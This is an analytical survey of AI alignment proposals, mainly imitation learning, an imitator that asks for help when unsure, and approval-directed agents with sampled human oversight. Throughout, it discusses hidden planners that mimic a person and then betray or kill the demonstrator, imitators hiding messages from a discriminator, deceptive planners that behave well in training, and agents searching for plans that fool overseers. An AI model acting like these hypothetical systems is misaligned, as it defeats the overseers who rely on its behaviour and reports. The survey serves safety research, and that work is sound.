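One way to judge an imitation is to use a discriminator, like Eva in Christiano's game. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the discriminator can catch it by checking the grid, and the developers learn that the imitator is failing. If there is an efficient way to imitate the person, the imitator can score well by using it.

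But the discriminator only penalises differences it can detect. Suppose people draw cats, and the imitator draws cats with messages hidden in the pixels. If the discriminator can't find the messages, the imitator still gets a perfect score. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. It's easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else.

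The other way is to wait for the person's actual answer and score the imitator by the probability it had given to that answer:

$$\text{score} = \ln q(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}).$$

An imitator that gave the real answer a probability of 1/4 scores about −1.39, and one that gave it a probability of 1 scores 0. With this scoring, nobody has to find the hidden messages, because any probability the imitator gives to doctored drawings is probability it can't give to genuine ones, which lowers its average score.

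The fall may be tiny, though. In Yudkowsky's example, people exchange a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest imitator could do serious damage by having a chance to doctor a billion of them. It has to take only about one part in a million of its probability away from the genuine messages. After $n$ checks against a real person, its odds relative to an honest imitator are multiplied by about

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n,$$

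which is 0.37 after a million checks and roughly 1/1000 after 7 million. With a million imitators to choose from, some dishonest ones would get ahead by luck, so Yudkowsky doubles the figure to 14 million. Each check takes a day of a person's thought, which makes about 38,000 years in total. He wasn't sure of the calculation, and thought the true figure might be 14 million for each dishonest imitator. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method could get by with a small, fixed number of checks for each one.

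Scoring by probability may also be inefficient even when imitation is efficient. Suppose a person answers by picking two large prime numbers and multiplying them. A program can easily do the same. But to show that it gave a high probability to the person's number, the program may have to factor that number, and no known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer.

Language models need little compute to score an answer. They write it in small pieces and give each piece a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This doesn't guarantee that a model of practical size can find good probabilities. Cohen responds that supervised learning should suffice, since the existence of humans suggests that workable approximations to ideal reasoning are possible. He admits that this is a "non-answer".

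It's also hard to tell from the score whether the imitator is any good. If a Sudoku has one solution and a person always solves it, an imitator could in principle predict their answer perfectly and score 0. For an essay, the best possible score depends on how unpredictable the writer is, which nobody knows. A disappointing score might mean that the imitator is bad or that the writer has many equally good ways to say something.

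Even the best prediction the data allow may not be good enough. In a comment to Christiano, Yudkowsky (2015) describes ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI reasonably predicts "red" again, and the person is appalled. Human judgement might likewise turn out differently in a new case without anything in the earlier cases to indicate it, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

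Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagines an important remark that a person makes in at least one of every hundred rounds of instructions. An imitator that always gives the most likely answer would leave the remark out of all hundred rounds, which would be catastrophic. Sampling answers with the right probabilities, as Cohen's imitator does, only partly helps. If the imitator treats each round separately and makes the remark 1% of the time, it will still omit it from all hundred rounds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To avoid this, the imitator has to keep track of what it hasn't yet said and become more likely to say it, as the person would.

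### Can an imitator learn as a person does?

Cohen's plan had another problem with memory. He had suggested that the copies could, among other jobs, learn new skills from a textbook. Dai pointed out that in a version where people keep supplying data while the copies work, the copies run so fast that the people can't have seen everything the copies have. Cohen withdrew the textbook example. He also agreed that even a perfect copy in this version would resemble a programmer who loses their memory between steps and has to rely on notes.

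Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that something like this affects imitation in general. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Byrnes's example is a 15-year-old who becomes an expert over the next twenty years, which involves new ways of thinking as well as new facts. He thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, but can't imitate the process by which they learn, at least not well enough to build up a field of knowledge that is missing from the training data.

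Byrnes explains this with a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. It starts out playing at random and improves over a million rounds by adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it plays, after each round. Suppose a language-model-style imitator watches all of this, and developers then freeze the imitator's own weights. To keep improving and eventually find strategies that the original program hadn't yet discovered, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights, using only the temporary values it computes while running. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice.

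Byrnes makes an exception for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power that considers every possible program, because it would eventually find the learning algorithm itself and run it. The formal version of Cohen's proposal is close to this ideal, since it predicts people by weighing a very large class of possible programs. Byrnes's objection therefore applies only to approximations of Cohen's imitator that are feasible to run.

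Several people have replied to Byrnes that a language model can write notes to itself. In response, he imagines training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read without changing its weights. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Understanding eigenvectors requires first knowing what a matrix is, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to work through all such steps.

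By writing notes, a model can in one sense get around its fixed number of layers, because it can write down a conclusion and start from it on the next pass. Byrnes replies that the notes are just more textbook, which the model has to understand from scratch every time it produces a word. One of his critics thinks RL could teach a model to write explanations that it can absorb quickly, and adds that automating AI research may not require so many new concepts. This seems a reasonable reply to the claim that no text could ever be enough. But as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are guessing about its result.

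Another objection is that the limit comes from transformers and has little to do with imitation, since a transformer trained by RL has the same number of layers. A network that carries a large memory forward from step to step could in principle imitate a learner. Byrnes accepts this but doesn't believe training would find such a solution in practice. One commenter trained a small network of this type to imitate an algorithm for choosing between slot machines. It was trained only on runs of 50 steps, but it kept learning successfully up to step 100. This is a real case of imitated learning, but a very easy one, because the algorithm only keeps a few running counts and averages.

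For harder tasks, Byrnes proposes stopping the teacher's training early and seeing whether the imitator goes on to beat everything it saw the teacher do. A commenter misread a graph from a published experiment on fairly basic control tasks as showing that an imitator had already done this. The imitator had probably watched the teacher for much longer than the graph showed, so it may have copied what the teacher eventually learned.

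Developers could instead let the copy's weights keep changing after training. Some methods already turn a document directly into a small change to a model's weights, although Byrnes doesn't think these amount to continual learning in his sense. Safety depends heavily on what drives the changes. In Byrnes's example, an agent learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, then continues to learn by RL from its score. It would soon stop being kind to them. The argument that a faithful copy is safe therefore applies to the agent only before this further learning begins.

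One of Byrnes's critics would keep imitation as the only objective but also use it to train the learning process, so that the copy's weights change in whatever way makes it learn as a person does. He sees no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but agrees that it has to start with a good continual learning algorithm. It would presumably also need recordings of people learning difficult things over months or years, which are much harder to get than examples of what people already know.

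## An imitator that asks for help when unsure

An AI that imitates a person may not need to be accurate everywhere if it can tell when it is unsure and hand the decision back to that person, the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe such an imitator and prove limits on how far its behaviour can stray from the demonstrator's. It starts with no knowledge of the demonstrator and asks for help often at first, then less as it learns.

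Earlier theory about imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a learner that can't start again. This is harder because one mistake can take the learner somewhere the person it imitates would never have gone, where it has no examples to copy.

### How it decides when to ask

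The imitator has a collection of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability to every action after any history of events, and each has a weight, which is how strongly the imitator believes that the model is true. When the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights.

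Before each action, it ranks the models by weight and sets the improbable ones aside. A model stays in use if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the developers choose. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in use gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator spends the remainder, $\theta$, on asking the demonstrator to choose:

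$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \text{ in use}} \pi(a).$$

Suppose the imitator is copying a clerk who either pays or refuses refunds. One model gives a probability of 0.9 to paying and 0.1 to refusing, and another gives 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator pays with probability 0.7, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.2. If a third model gives 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator's probability of paying falls to 0.2, its probability of refusing stays at 0.1, and its probability of asking rises to 0.7.

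Whether the imitator uses the third model depends on $\alpha$. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, it uses all three. If it then asks and the clerk pays the refund, the weights become about 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03, the third model falls below the cut-off, and the probability of asking about the next similar refund drops to 0.2. If $\alpha$ had been 0.2, the imitator would have ignored the third model from the start. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious and gives the clerk more work.

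As long as the true model is in use, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action on its own. If we include the times when it asks and the demonstrator takes the action, the total probability is at most $1 + \theta$ times the demonstrator's own. For example, if the clerk's true probabilities are 0.7 for payment and 0.3 for refusal, asking with probability 0.2 leads to payment 84% of the time and refusal 16% of the time. Anything the clerk would never do still has probability zero.

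The probability of any single disastrous action can therefore at most double. But if a disaster takes twenty unlikely actions in a row, each could become nearly twice as likely, and the whole sequence could become up to about a million times as likely. To limit this increase, Cohen and colleagues have to show that disagreement between the models shrinks over time.

### The theorems

Write $w$ for the weight that the true model has at the start and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of possible actions. The main theorem limits the expected sum, over the imitator's whole lifetime, of the cubes of its probabilities of asking:

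$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

If the imitator kept asking at a steady rate, this sum would be infinite. Its requests must therefore become rarer, though they might never stop.

The other results require the true model to stay in use. The probability that it always does is at least $1 - \alpha/w$, so developers should set $\alpha$ well below $w$. If the true model stays in use, the imitator's probabilities converge on the demonstrator's. Over $t$ steps, the KL divergence between what happens under the imitator and under the demonstrator grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. Roughly, this is because each step adds at most $\ln(1+\theta) \le \theta$ nats, and the limit on the cubes of $\theta$ keeps the sum of the $\theta$s below a multiple of $t^{2/3}$.

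The last theorem shows that if an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. This theorem and the one about divergence also assume that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who takes it.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an imaginary travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, an employee makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the choice. That makes 12 probabilities with three possible values each, so there are $3^{12}$ = 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits if their recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the correct set. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked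 for help about 487 times per run on average. About 12,300 steps per run required a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of them.

The theorems guarantee far less than this. With the experiment's $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ and equal starting weights, the limit on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, even though the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The theorem about unlikely events is just as loose. For a run of that length, it gives no useful limit for an event unless the employee would cause it with a probability below roughly $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. In practice it covers things she would never do, but not her rare accidents. Cohen thinks much tighter limits should be possible.

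All this assumes that one of the models is exactly right. The collection can be very broad, for example every program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input, with more weight on shorter programs. But Cohen and colleagues accept that the assumption is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They think the imitator is plausibly safe if the closest model is, but they haven't proved it. They also have no general way to estimate $w$, which developers need in order to choose $\alpha$. If every model in use makes the same mistake, the imitator makes it too, without asking for help.

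### Planners inside the imitator

People make plans, so a good imitation of a person probably has to contain something that plans. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) argues that training is unlikely to reproduce a person's planning exactly, and that a nearly correct version could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the imitator might learn to plan without that limit. Krueger clarified in a comment that he feared a planner stronger than a person, because unlimited planning is probably simpler to describe than the human kind. He was unsure how serious the problem is, since the errors might be harmless and developers might be able to exclude models that plan.

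Cohen replied that the evidence would eliminate such a planner. A model in which the person plans without limits towards some goal will usually predict that the person tries to take over the world. The person doesn't, so the model quickly loses its weight. A model with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal might survive, but Cohen doesn't see why it would be very dangerous.

Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of neural networks, which don't learn as Bayesian predictors do. He suspects that a network learns partly through sudden insights, so it might discover planning in general before it learns the limits that people put on their planning. It would then be a dangerous planner for some time during training. It could only do harm if it could affect the world during that time, which developers can often prevent by letting it act only after training.

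Cohen's reply works only against planners whose wrong predictions expose them early. A hidden planner could predict the person perfectly for years, keeping as much weight as an honest model, and then make one false prediction when acting on it would do the most harm. The asking imitator can handle this case. Suppose a thousand of the models in use predict with certainty that the clerk will now send the company's savings to a stranger, and one honest model predicts with certainty that she will leave them alone. The lowest probability that any model gives to each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask. The clerk leaves the money alone, and this one answer eliminates all thousand models that predicted the transfer.

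The honest model must still be in use at that moment. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen's post presenting the result, imagined 10 billion models with equal weights. All but one would behave well until the demonstrator was distracted, then kill the demonstrator. With $\alpha$ at 1/10,000, the imitator uses only 10,000 of the models, which almost certainly don't include the honest one, and the demonstrator dies. Every later request goes unanswered, so the imitator eventually concludes that the demonstrator's policy was to do nothing. With $\alpha$ below one in 10 billion, the imitator uses every model and asks for help in time.

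This method requires less of the overseer than most others. The clerk only has to do what she would have done anyway, without noticing the hidden planner or understanding its plan. But she must be available at any moment a hidden planner might choose, and the imitator must be able to wait for her safely. Christiano wondered whether many such systems might all stop to ask at the same time.

### How many requests?

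Christiano also pointed out that the number of requests can grow in proportion to $1/w$, even if the demonstrator never acts at random. In his example there are $N$ models, one of them honest, and $N$ decisions. On all but one of the decisions, a single dishonest model disagrees with the rest. On the remaining decision, every dishonest model recommends the same catastrophic action, and only the honest model disagrees. The imitator can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask about all $N$.

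Cohen and colleagues prove a much worse limit. It grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$. If the true model starts with one millionth of the weight, the limit is more than $10^{24}$.

Cohen expects most of the learning to go faster. If each answer halves the weight on wrong models, 40 answers leave about a trillionth of that weight. He thinks the early answers will have roughly this effect, because most wrong models are wrong about ordinary things. Hidden planners get ordinary things right, so the early answers don't rule them out. The number of further requests then depends on how much weight the hidden planners have compared with the honest model.

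The researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that makes this precise for a predictable demonstrator with two options. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most weight that all the dishonest models together could have at the start, and $\delta$ the least that the honest one could have. The imitator acts if the models that support one option outweigh the others by more than $\varepsilon$, since the dishonest models can't then have tipped the balance. It also acts if all the surviving models agree. Otherwise it asks. At first, each answer eliminates about half the weight. Later, each eliminates at least one model with a weight of $\delta$ or more. The total number of requests is roughly

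$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and $\delta$ at 0.00001, this is about 110. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the question for predictable people, and guessed that imitating people who act partly at random would take about $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ requests.

He worried mainly about the size of $\varepsilon/\delta$. For models a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if an honest model took 100 more bits to describe than an effective dishonest one. If each extra bit halves a model's starting weight, a 100-bit gap makes the ratio $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and nobody could answer that many requests.

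Cohen expects the honest model to be shorter than a dishonest one. A dishonest model has to predict both what the person would do and when to betray them, so the part that predicts the person should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can write and run a long one. A short planner might similarly produce a detailed model of a person. He added that if Cohen is right, developers can use the simplest model and skip the requests for help. Cohen agreed that this was his main expectation, and said he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

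Christiano has also described how a very short dishonest model might work. A program could describe a universe in which intelligent beings evolve and realise that someone may be using programs like the one describing their universe to make predictions. The beings supply accurate predictions until a false one would serve their interests. Because they care only about worlds worth influencing, they have fewer worlds to choose from, which shortens the description. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model could be shorter still by directly describing the worlds worth influencing and leaving out the beings. They say Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the AI systems people will build.

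The two also disagreed about timing. A single answer from the demonstrator eliminates all the hidden planners if they act at once, but if a billion of them act at different moments, the demonstrator has to answer a billion times. Christiano argued that anyone unwilling to answer that often would suffer serious losses. Cohen replied that no hidden planner gains by sacrificing itself to wear the demonstrator down for the others. The imitator also asks whenever there is enough disagreement, however often it has asked before, though this protects people only if they keep answering.

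### How much computing?

The imitator has to consult every model in use before each action. This is easy with half a million simple models of a travel agent. But Christiano expects efficient learning methods to run one model most of the time, as a neural network does, so consulting many would multiply the computation per action by about $\varepsilon/\delta$. Even if $\varepsilon/\delta$ were only 1,000, few people would choose this imitator over an ordinary one.

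Hubinger doubted that developers would use a method like this even if they had far more computing power. Gradient descent works on a single network, which is much more efficient than keeping track of every possible model, and it doesn't produce a list of the most probable alternatives. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and having the system ask for help when they disagree. Hubinger answered that similarly trained networks tend to behave alike, and that larger ones seem to do so even more. If the networks share a flaw, they will agree, and the system won't ask for help when it should. Cohen accepted this and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

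A version that is practical to run would therefore need at least one honest model among a handful of networks. The theorems assume there is one but provide no way to check.

### Do ordinary imitators need this protection?

If ordinary training rarely produces hidden planners, developers may not need all these requests. Cohen and Hutter defend ordinary imitators in their November 2025 *AI Magazine* paper. Their replies to three of the six counterarguments matter most when computing power is limited, because a limited system benefits more from taking shortcuts or planning how it uses its resources.

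Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor sometimes has to decide what to think about, so part of it might pursue accurate prediction as a goal and try to take over the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to believe it could affect the world. Its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest accurate account of their effects covers only that computation. To include the outside world, it would need an additional theory of how its choices affect things there, and it has never observed such an effect.

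They also answer Krueger's concern that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is simpler to learn than "achieve it as a person would". They think that a system clever enough to take over the world could tell human planning from optimal planning. It would also be odd for the system to learn that people plan optimally in a few situations and like humans in the rest, since a single rule is simpler. If a small change to the system would make it explain the data better, training will probably make that change. This is reassuring about a large network after long training, but less so about one that is only partly trained or too small to represent the better explanation.

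Another argument, from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, is that a planner inside a network might perform well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network must also have a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner only has to approve whatever this part produces, which they point out takes no planning. Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or put its parameters to better use.

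Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network. One could also object that gradient descent changes a parameter only if the change would affect the output. If the planner approves everything by a wide margin, small changes to it may have almost no effect, so training might leave it largely unchanged. Cohen and Hutter think it very unlikely that a planner could arrange this when approving is its only safe choice, but they offer no experiment to settle the question.

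Cohen and Hutter's basic argument is that taking control and accepting extinction would be out of character for a person. After Vasco Grilo shared a preprint of their paper on a forum in April 2024, one reader objected that nobody has controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, so this is little evidence of what people would do if they could. Grilo answered that most people lose interest in more wealth and power beyond a certain point, and that a good imitation would too. The reader thought that more than a tenth of people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could. They still agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because they didn't expect it to produce systems powerful enough to take control.

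This objection weakens the claim that seizing power would be out of character, but not the claim that few people would accept human extinction. It therefore matters more for tyranny, which Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't cover. It is also more serious for Cohen's plan to run many copies of a household at high speed, because the copies could together do things that the people they imitate never had the chance to do, and there would be no recordings of how those people would behave.

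## The approval-directed agent

Christiano's other main proposal replaces demonstrations with approval. His post on Arbital again calls the AI system Arthur and its overseer Hugh. For each available action $a$, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\max} \; \mathbb{E}[\text{Hugh's rating of } a].$$

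If Arthur could answer questions in plain English, we could ask him roughly how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to rate it. Arthur acts on the predicted rating, usually without asking Hugh.

### The weaker of the two sets the limit

A chess program with the goal of winning plays whatever moves win. An approval-directed one plays the moves that its overseer, Hugh, would think good. It won't play a winning sacrifice that Hugh would still call a blunder after hours at the board. It also won't play one if it can't predict that Hugh would eventually see the point. Its decisions are therefore limited by Hugh's judgment or by its ability to predict that judgment, whichever is weaker.

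Christiano offers several ways to raise Hugh's side of the limit, which work because the rating is mostly hypothetical. Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second. But someone who thought for a thousand years might stop caring about the real world or become convinced they were living in a simulation, so Christiano prefers a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

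Hugh can also rate smaller decisions. In chess, he could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine next, and the final move would follow from those choices. If Arthur makes billions of small choices a second and each one reflects hours of hypothetical thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

Hugh could also have powerful computers and many assistants. Christiano lists hindsight as well, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for advance approval. If the rating depends on what Hugh later sees, Arthur again has a reason to influence what Hugh sees.

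Finally, a better overseer can replace the original one. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to choose a stronger overseer, help him rate actions, or oversee a more capable successor himself. Iterated amplification turns this idea into a training method.

None of this raises the limit set by Arthur's ability. Arthur has to predict in a moment where hours of thought would lead, and in chess that takes much of the skill needed to do the analysis. Saving Hugh time therefore requires a more capable Arthur.

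### Crossing the bridge

Arthur doesn't need to predict the rating exactly, but uncertainty about it can lead to bad choices. In Christiano's example, Arthur can drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for sure whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a detour, and Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. The expected ratings are then

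$$\text{drive: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99, \qquad \text{detour: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01,$$

so Arthur drives. Hugh's ratings show which action is best but not how much worse the other one is.

One remedy is for the ratings to reflect the stakes. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.95 to the detour and −100 to a collapse. Driving now has an expected rating of

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01,$$

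and Arthur takes the detour. With these ratings, Arthur would cross only if the chance of collapse were below about 1 in 2,000.

An imitator can't get this information from Hugh's choices. Hugh would drive across in 99 cases out of 100, so an imitator that matched his probabilities would drive 99% of the time, including on most of the occasions when the bridge is about to fall. Approval has an advantage here, but it depends on accurate predictions. If we rescale the same three ratings to run from 0 to 1, the detour scores 0.9995 and driving has an expected score of 0.99, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted ratings could lead Arthur to drive onto the bridge.

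The other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew. Driving then earns a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that both are easier to use if he understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. When the stakes are high, Hugh should also sometimes insist that Arthur ask him in person, even when Arthur has predicted him correctly, so that Arthur also asks when it is confident but wrong.

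In this example Hugh knows more than Arthur, but the reverse is more dangerous. Suppose Arthur's sensors detect a crack in the bridge that Hugh wouldn't find in hours of study. Arthur expects Hugh to approve of the crossing, so it drives across. The original question avoids this problem by supposing that Hugh understood the situation, but someone still has to ensure that the ratings used in training reflect that understanding.

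Christiano states the general requirement in another post on Arbital. Let $A(a)$ be the overseer's rating of an action, $V(a)$ how good the action really is by our values, and $E$ the evidence that Arthur has. If

$$\mathbb{E}[A(a) \mid E] = \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid E]$$

for every action and any evidence, then maximising the rating leads to the same choices as caring about our values directly. The crack breaks the equation, because Arthur's evidence lowers the expected value of crossing but not the expected rating.

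The overseer has to take account of whatever Arthur can work out, but can be wrong about other things. Christiano considers this realistic because the overseer might spend several hours on a decision that took Arthur a minute, and ask hundreds of questions of AI assistants as capable as Arthur. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* lists three conditions that must hold. The AI systems must be nearly as good at explaining their actions as at choosing them, though the explanations may take longer. With their help, the overseer must be able to judge an explanation as if she were as clever as they are. And the systems must not learn to undermine the evaluation. The first condition looks doubtful for a system that learned by trial and error, which may choose well without being able to explain why.

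### Rating only a sample

Having a person think carefully for a few hours about every decision would take far too much time. Christiano instead proposes counterfactual oversight, in which a system does what a person would have told it to do if it had asked. The Future of Life Institute's grant page for *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists $50,000 in recommended funding for his work on the idea.

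Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* explains the procedure. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. On heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives a judgement, perhaps long after the system has acted. On tails, no person gives a judgement. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads.

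Suppose a careful rating costs $300. If Hugh rates one decision in 1,000, oversight adds $0.30 to the average cost of a decision. If he rates one in 100,000, it adds $0.003. One person could oversee a warehouse with thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

Counterfactual oversight is close to ordinary supervised learning, but differs in when the examples to label are chosen. In supervised learning, developers usually collect labelled examples first and then release the system, which may meet situations unlike the examples. Under counterfactual oversight, decisions are chosen at random for labelling after the system has made them. As Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains, a system that can't predict which decisions will be chosen can't treat them differently from the rest. So if it behaves well on the sample, it should behave well in general.

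The ratings also have to train the agent, and a signal that arrives once in 1,000 decisions is a weak one. Christiano suggests combining it with a cheap reward $R$, such as the money the agent earned. The agent receives $R$ every time. In a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, the overseer also supplies a rating $A$, and the agent receives a correction of $(A-R)/\varepsilon$. On average the agent gets

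$$R + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{A-R}{\varepsilon} = A,$$

just as if Hugh had rated every decision. Suppose a trading program gets 0.8 for a profitable trade that Hugh would rate only 0.3, because it is legally dubious. With $\varepsilon$ at 1/1,000, the program receives 0.8 almost every time and an occasional correction of −500. The average is right, but learning from such a noisy signal would be slow.

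A learned prediction of Hugh's rating can replace the money. If the prediction is typically off by 0.01, the corrections shrink to about 10. Christiano thinks $\varepsilon$ can be roughly as small as the predictor's typical error. Here, that would mean rating one decision in 100, at $3 a decision, which is still cheap for a surgical plan but not for a line of code.

He hopes to need few ratings because the agent can learn most of what it needs from other data. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* describes an agent that has to please an alien overseer. It could watch how the aliens behave, infer what they want (inverse reinforcement learning), and help them get it. The agent then needs only enough ratings to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to what the aliens seem to want. Unlike an agent built to pursue the inferred goal, it can depart from that goal whenever it predicts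 that the overseer would object.

Christiano aims for aligned AI to have a modest extra cost that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the AI. He suspects society could cope if it were 10% more expensive than the alternative, or even twice as expensive.

### Rare mistakes and wrong predictions

The low cost per decision is misleading if the mistakes that matter are rare. Suppose Arthur makes a particular disastrous mistake once in a million decisions, and Hugh rates one decision in 1,000. On average, a billion decisions will pass before Hugh rates one that contains the mistake. By then Arthur will have made it about 1,000 times, and the ratings will have cost $300 million.

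Sampling is therefore enough only if no single decision matters very much, a condition the post *low stakes alignment* makes explicit. If the payoff from each action is small, developers can train on the decisions that come up and focus on average performance. The condition also rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources, because further training must have time to correct a system before anything irreversible happens.

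Christiano says that the need to handle adversarial errors sets the minimum rate of oversight. A hidden planner wouldn't know which decisions Hugh will rate, but it could accept a 1 in 1,000 risk that he rates a harmful one. If the rating arrives hours after the action, it won't stop the action even when Hugh does rate that decision. A pause before the action takes effect, as in "meeting halfway", would help, but only for the decisions sampled for rating.

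The scheme also depends on how well Arthur predicts the ratings between samples. Christiano expects a weak predictor to make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught, though not because its goals differ from the overseer's. A strong predictor might do better than a real person, who may be rushed or upset when deciding. He suggests testing this by recording the circumstances of past decisions and checking whether the AI or a person better predicts what someone would conclude after long deliberation.

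He also expects most errors to be harmless. In a post on Arbital, he argues that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that users don't want their assistant to kill them. And if Hugh is too apathetic to rate carefully, Arthur should turn out half-hearted rather than hostile. These arguments are reassuring about gross misunderstandings, but less so about a plan that looks good to Hugh's model and would horrify Hugh.

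Christiano is less comfortable when Arthur's only definition of approval comes from examples. Arthur then learns to predict whatever rating someone eventually enters, and that person might not be Hugh. If Arthur expects a thief to break in and give unlocking the door the top rating, it unlocks the door, which may be what gives the thief access to the ratings. Christiano wouldn't use this version where the stakes are high.

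### Approval of the thinking as well as the action

Arthur has to think to predict Hugh's ratings, and that thinking could itself be a search for whatever scores highest. Christiano would prefer Arthur to choose its internal steps by approval too. Arthur would then run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, even if another calculation would lead to a higher rating.

The difference matters because Hugh makes mistakes. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful, but Hugh would give it full marks because he would misunderstand it. If Arthur considers ten plans, the chance that one of them is like this is about 1 in 100,000. But if it searches ten million for the highest rating, it will almost certainly find one. An agent that only maximises reported approval has no reason to reject it.

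An agent that is approval-directed internally would first have to decide to search through millions of plans for whatever impresses Hugh. Hugh can disapprove of that search even if he doesn't recognise the harmful plan.

Hugh can also misjudge a method of searching. Small steps are easier to understand, but a million acceptable steps may lead to a decision that he doesn't understand. Christiano accepts this and calls it "a feature, not a bug", because it is how the whole system can become smarter than Hugh. But Hugh can then no longer check the decision directly, so the approach depends on good steps adding up to a good decision. Christiano argues that they do if Hugh's judgements are coherent, but it would be hard for anyone to stay coherent over a million judgements.

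Arthur can't choose every step by working out whether Hugh would approve, because working that out also takes steps. At the lowest level, Arthur follows its program, or rules of thumb that somebody chose because they tend to produce approved behaviour. Christiano points out that a goal-directed program works the same way.

Imitation limits the search more directly than approval does. A person deciding what to do considers a few options, most of them familiar, so an imitator that predicts the person's choice is less likely to end up with a strange option that human judgement can't handle. One commenter, in a later discussion of agents without goals of their own, thought approval much riskier for this reason.

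It isn't obvious how to train an agent that is approval-directed internally. Christiano at first doubted that developers could find one by searching over candidate systems and testing them from the outside, because they would have little data on approval and no control over how the system thinks. A system that earned approval in every test might also stop seeking it elsewhere, much as people were selected for reproduction but don't reliably maximise their number of descendants. He later thought that such a search, or gradient descent, could probably produce approval-directed agents. It is unclear whether those agents would be approval-directed throughout their internal workings.

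Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, does not constrain the agent's internal steps, so the agent can still be rewarded for searching for actions that immediately fool the overseer.

### Three answers to wireheading

Wireheading means taking control of the source of one's own reward, like a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its brain and ignores its food. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) compares how approval-directed agents and two other kinds of agent deal with wireheading.

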